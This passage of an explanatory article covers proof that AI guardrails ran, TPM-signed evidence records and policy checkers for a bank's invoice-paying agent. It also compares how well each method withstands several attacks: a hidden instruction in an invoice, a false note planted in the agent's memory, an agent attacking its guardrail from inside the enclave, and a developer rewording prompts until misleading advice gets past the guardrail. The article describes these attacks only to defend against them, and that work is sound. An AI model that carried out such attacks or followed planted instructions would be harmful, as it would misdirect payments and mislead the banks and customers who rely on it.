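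The researchers warn against treating or advertising the proof as a guarantee of safety, because a guardrail can run and still fail. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also run his own copy, try different wordings until misleading financial advice gets through, and then publish that advice with a genuine proof.

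The private agent might also attack the guardrail from inside the enclave if it can run commands there. The researchers suggest allowing the developer to load only prompts and other material that cannot execute. Any tools would then have to belong to the public, measured program. In their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed hash covered the answer but not the question, so a developer could pass off a genuine answer as the reply to a different question. A bank should require the hash to cover both the question and the answer.

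### Records for a later dispute

If a bad payment gets through anyway, the bank and the furniture maker will want to know what the agent did. An ordinary log comes from the same software that may have misbehaved. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* compares such a log to one written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware evidence to the sealed flight recorder. The 2026 proposal combines the two by having a TPM sign a statement that contains a hash of the action's outcome and a new nonce.

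A reviewer then gets two verdicts, one on the action (Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate) and one on the platform (Attested, Contested or Expired). "Authorised, Contested" would worry a bank most, since it means that the action was authorised but the machine was not in the approved state.

The experiment used an emulated TPM and had four cases:

- With the correct state and a new nonce, the result was Attested.
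- After a change to the model's measurement, it was Contested.
- With an old statement in reply to a new nonce, it was Expired.
- When someone attached a false outcome to a genuine statement, the check failed.

The record was synthetic and used a placeholder instead of the model's real hash. The experiment therefore shows that the pieces fit together, but it provides no hardware protection. An auditor also couldn't rely on such a record alone to reproduce the model's answer. Model output is usually partly random, so she would also need the state of the random number generator, the settings and the same numerical software.

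When two organisations disagree, each normally brings a log it could have edited. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) proposes that the organisation requesting an action sign the action and its terms, and that the organisation performing it check them against fixed rules. For a payment, the agent would sign the supplier, account, amount and purchase-order number. If the bank also signed its decision, neither side could later produce a different version of the request.

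### Comparing the remedies

The four changes to the invoice agent are a fair test of these methods:

| Method | Hidden instruction | New tool | False note in memory | Script the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential, launch measurements only | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| New evidence before payment, with changes added to a register | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if measured software records scripts |
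| Run-time monitoring | Catches actions outside the profile | Catches an unlisted program or connection | Catches actions outside the profile | Catches an unlisted program or connection |
| Policy checker | Blocks forbidden actions | Blocks an unlisted tool | Blocks forbidden actions | Blocks forbidden actions if the script has no other way out |
| Signed record | Helps trace the payment | Helps trace its use | Helps trace the payment | Helps trace its actions |

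For the bank, the policy checker should come first because it is the only one of the five that can stop a bad payment regardless of what misled the model. New evidence before large payments then confirms that the checker and its rules are still in place. Monitoring seems less urgent for an agent that can act only through a small payment core than for one that writes and runs its own code.

### Is it pointless to attest the code?

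A sceptic could say that attestation covers the wrong thing. Much of an agent's program is a loop that sends text to a model and carries out the reply. The same code and weights may pay the right supplier on Tuesday and the wrong one on Wednesday because Wednesday's invoice contained a hidden instruction. The hash is identical on both days, so the bank cannot use it to decide which payment to trust.

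This is correct about predicting the model, but the bank can manage without a prediction if it knows what the agent is unable to do. The payment core refuses to sign without a matching purchase order, whatever the invoice says and whatever the model replies, provided that the core has no exploitable bug and gets its orders from a reliable source. Code enforces this limit, so attestation can show that it is in place. In Omega's tests, such limits held even when the attack had misled the model.

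The reply is weaker for an agent that gives legal advice, because no short rule can separate good advice from bad. The checker would probably have to be another model, which would make mistakes, as Llama Guard 3 did. Attestation can still tie an evaluator's test results to the model in use, but the customer has to judge the advice by those results.
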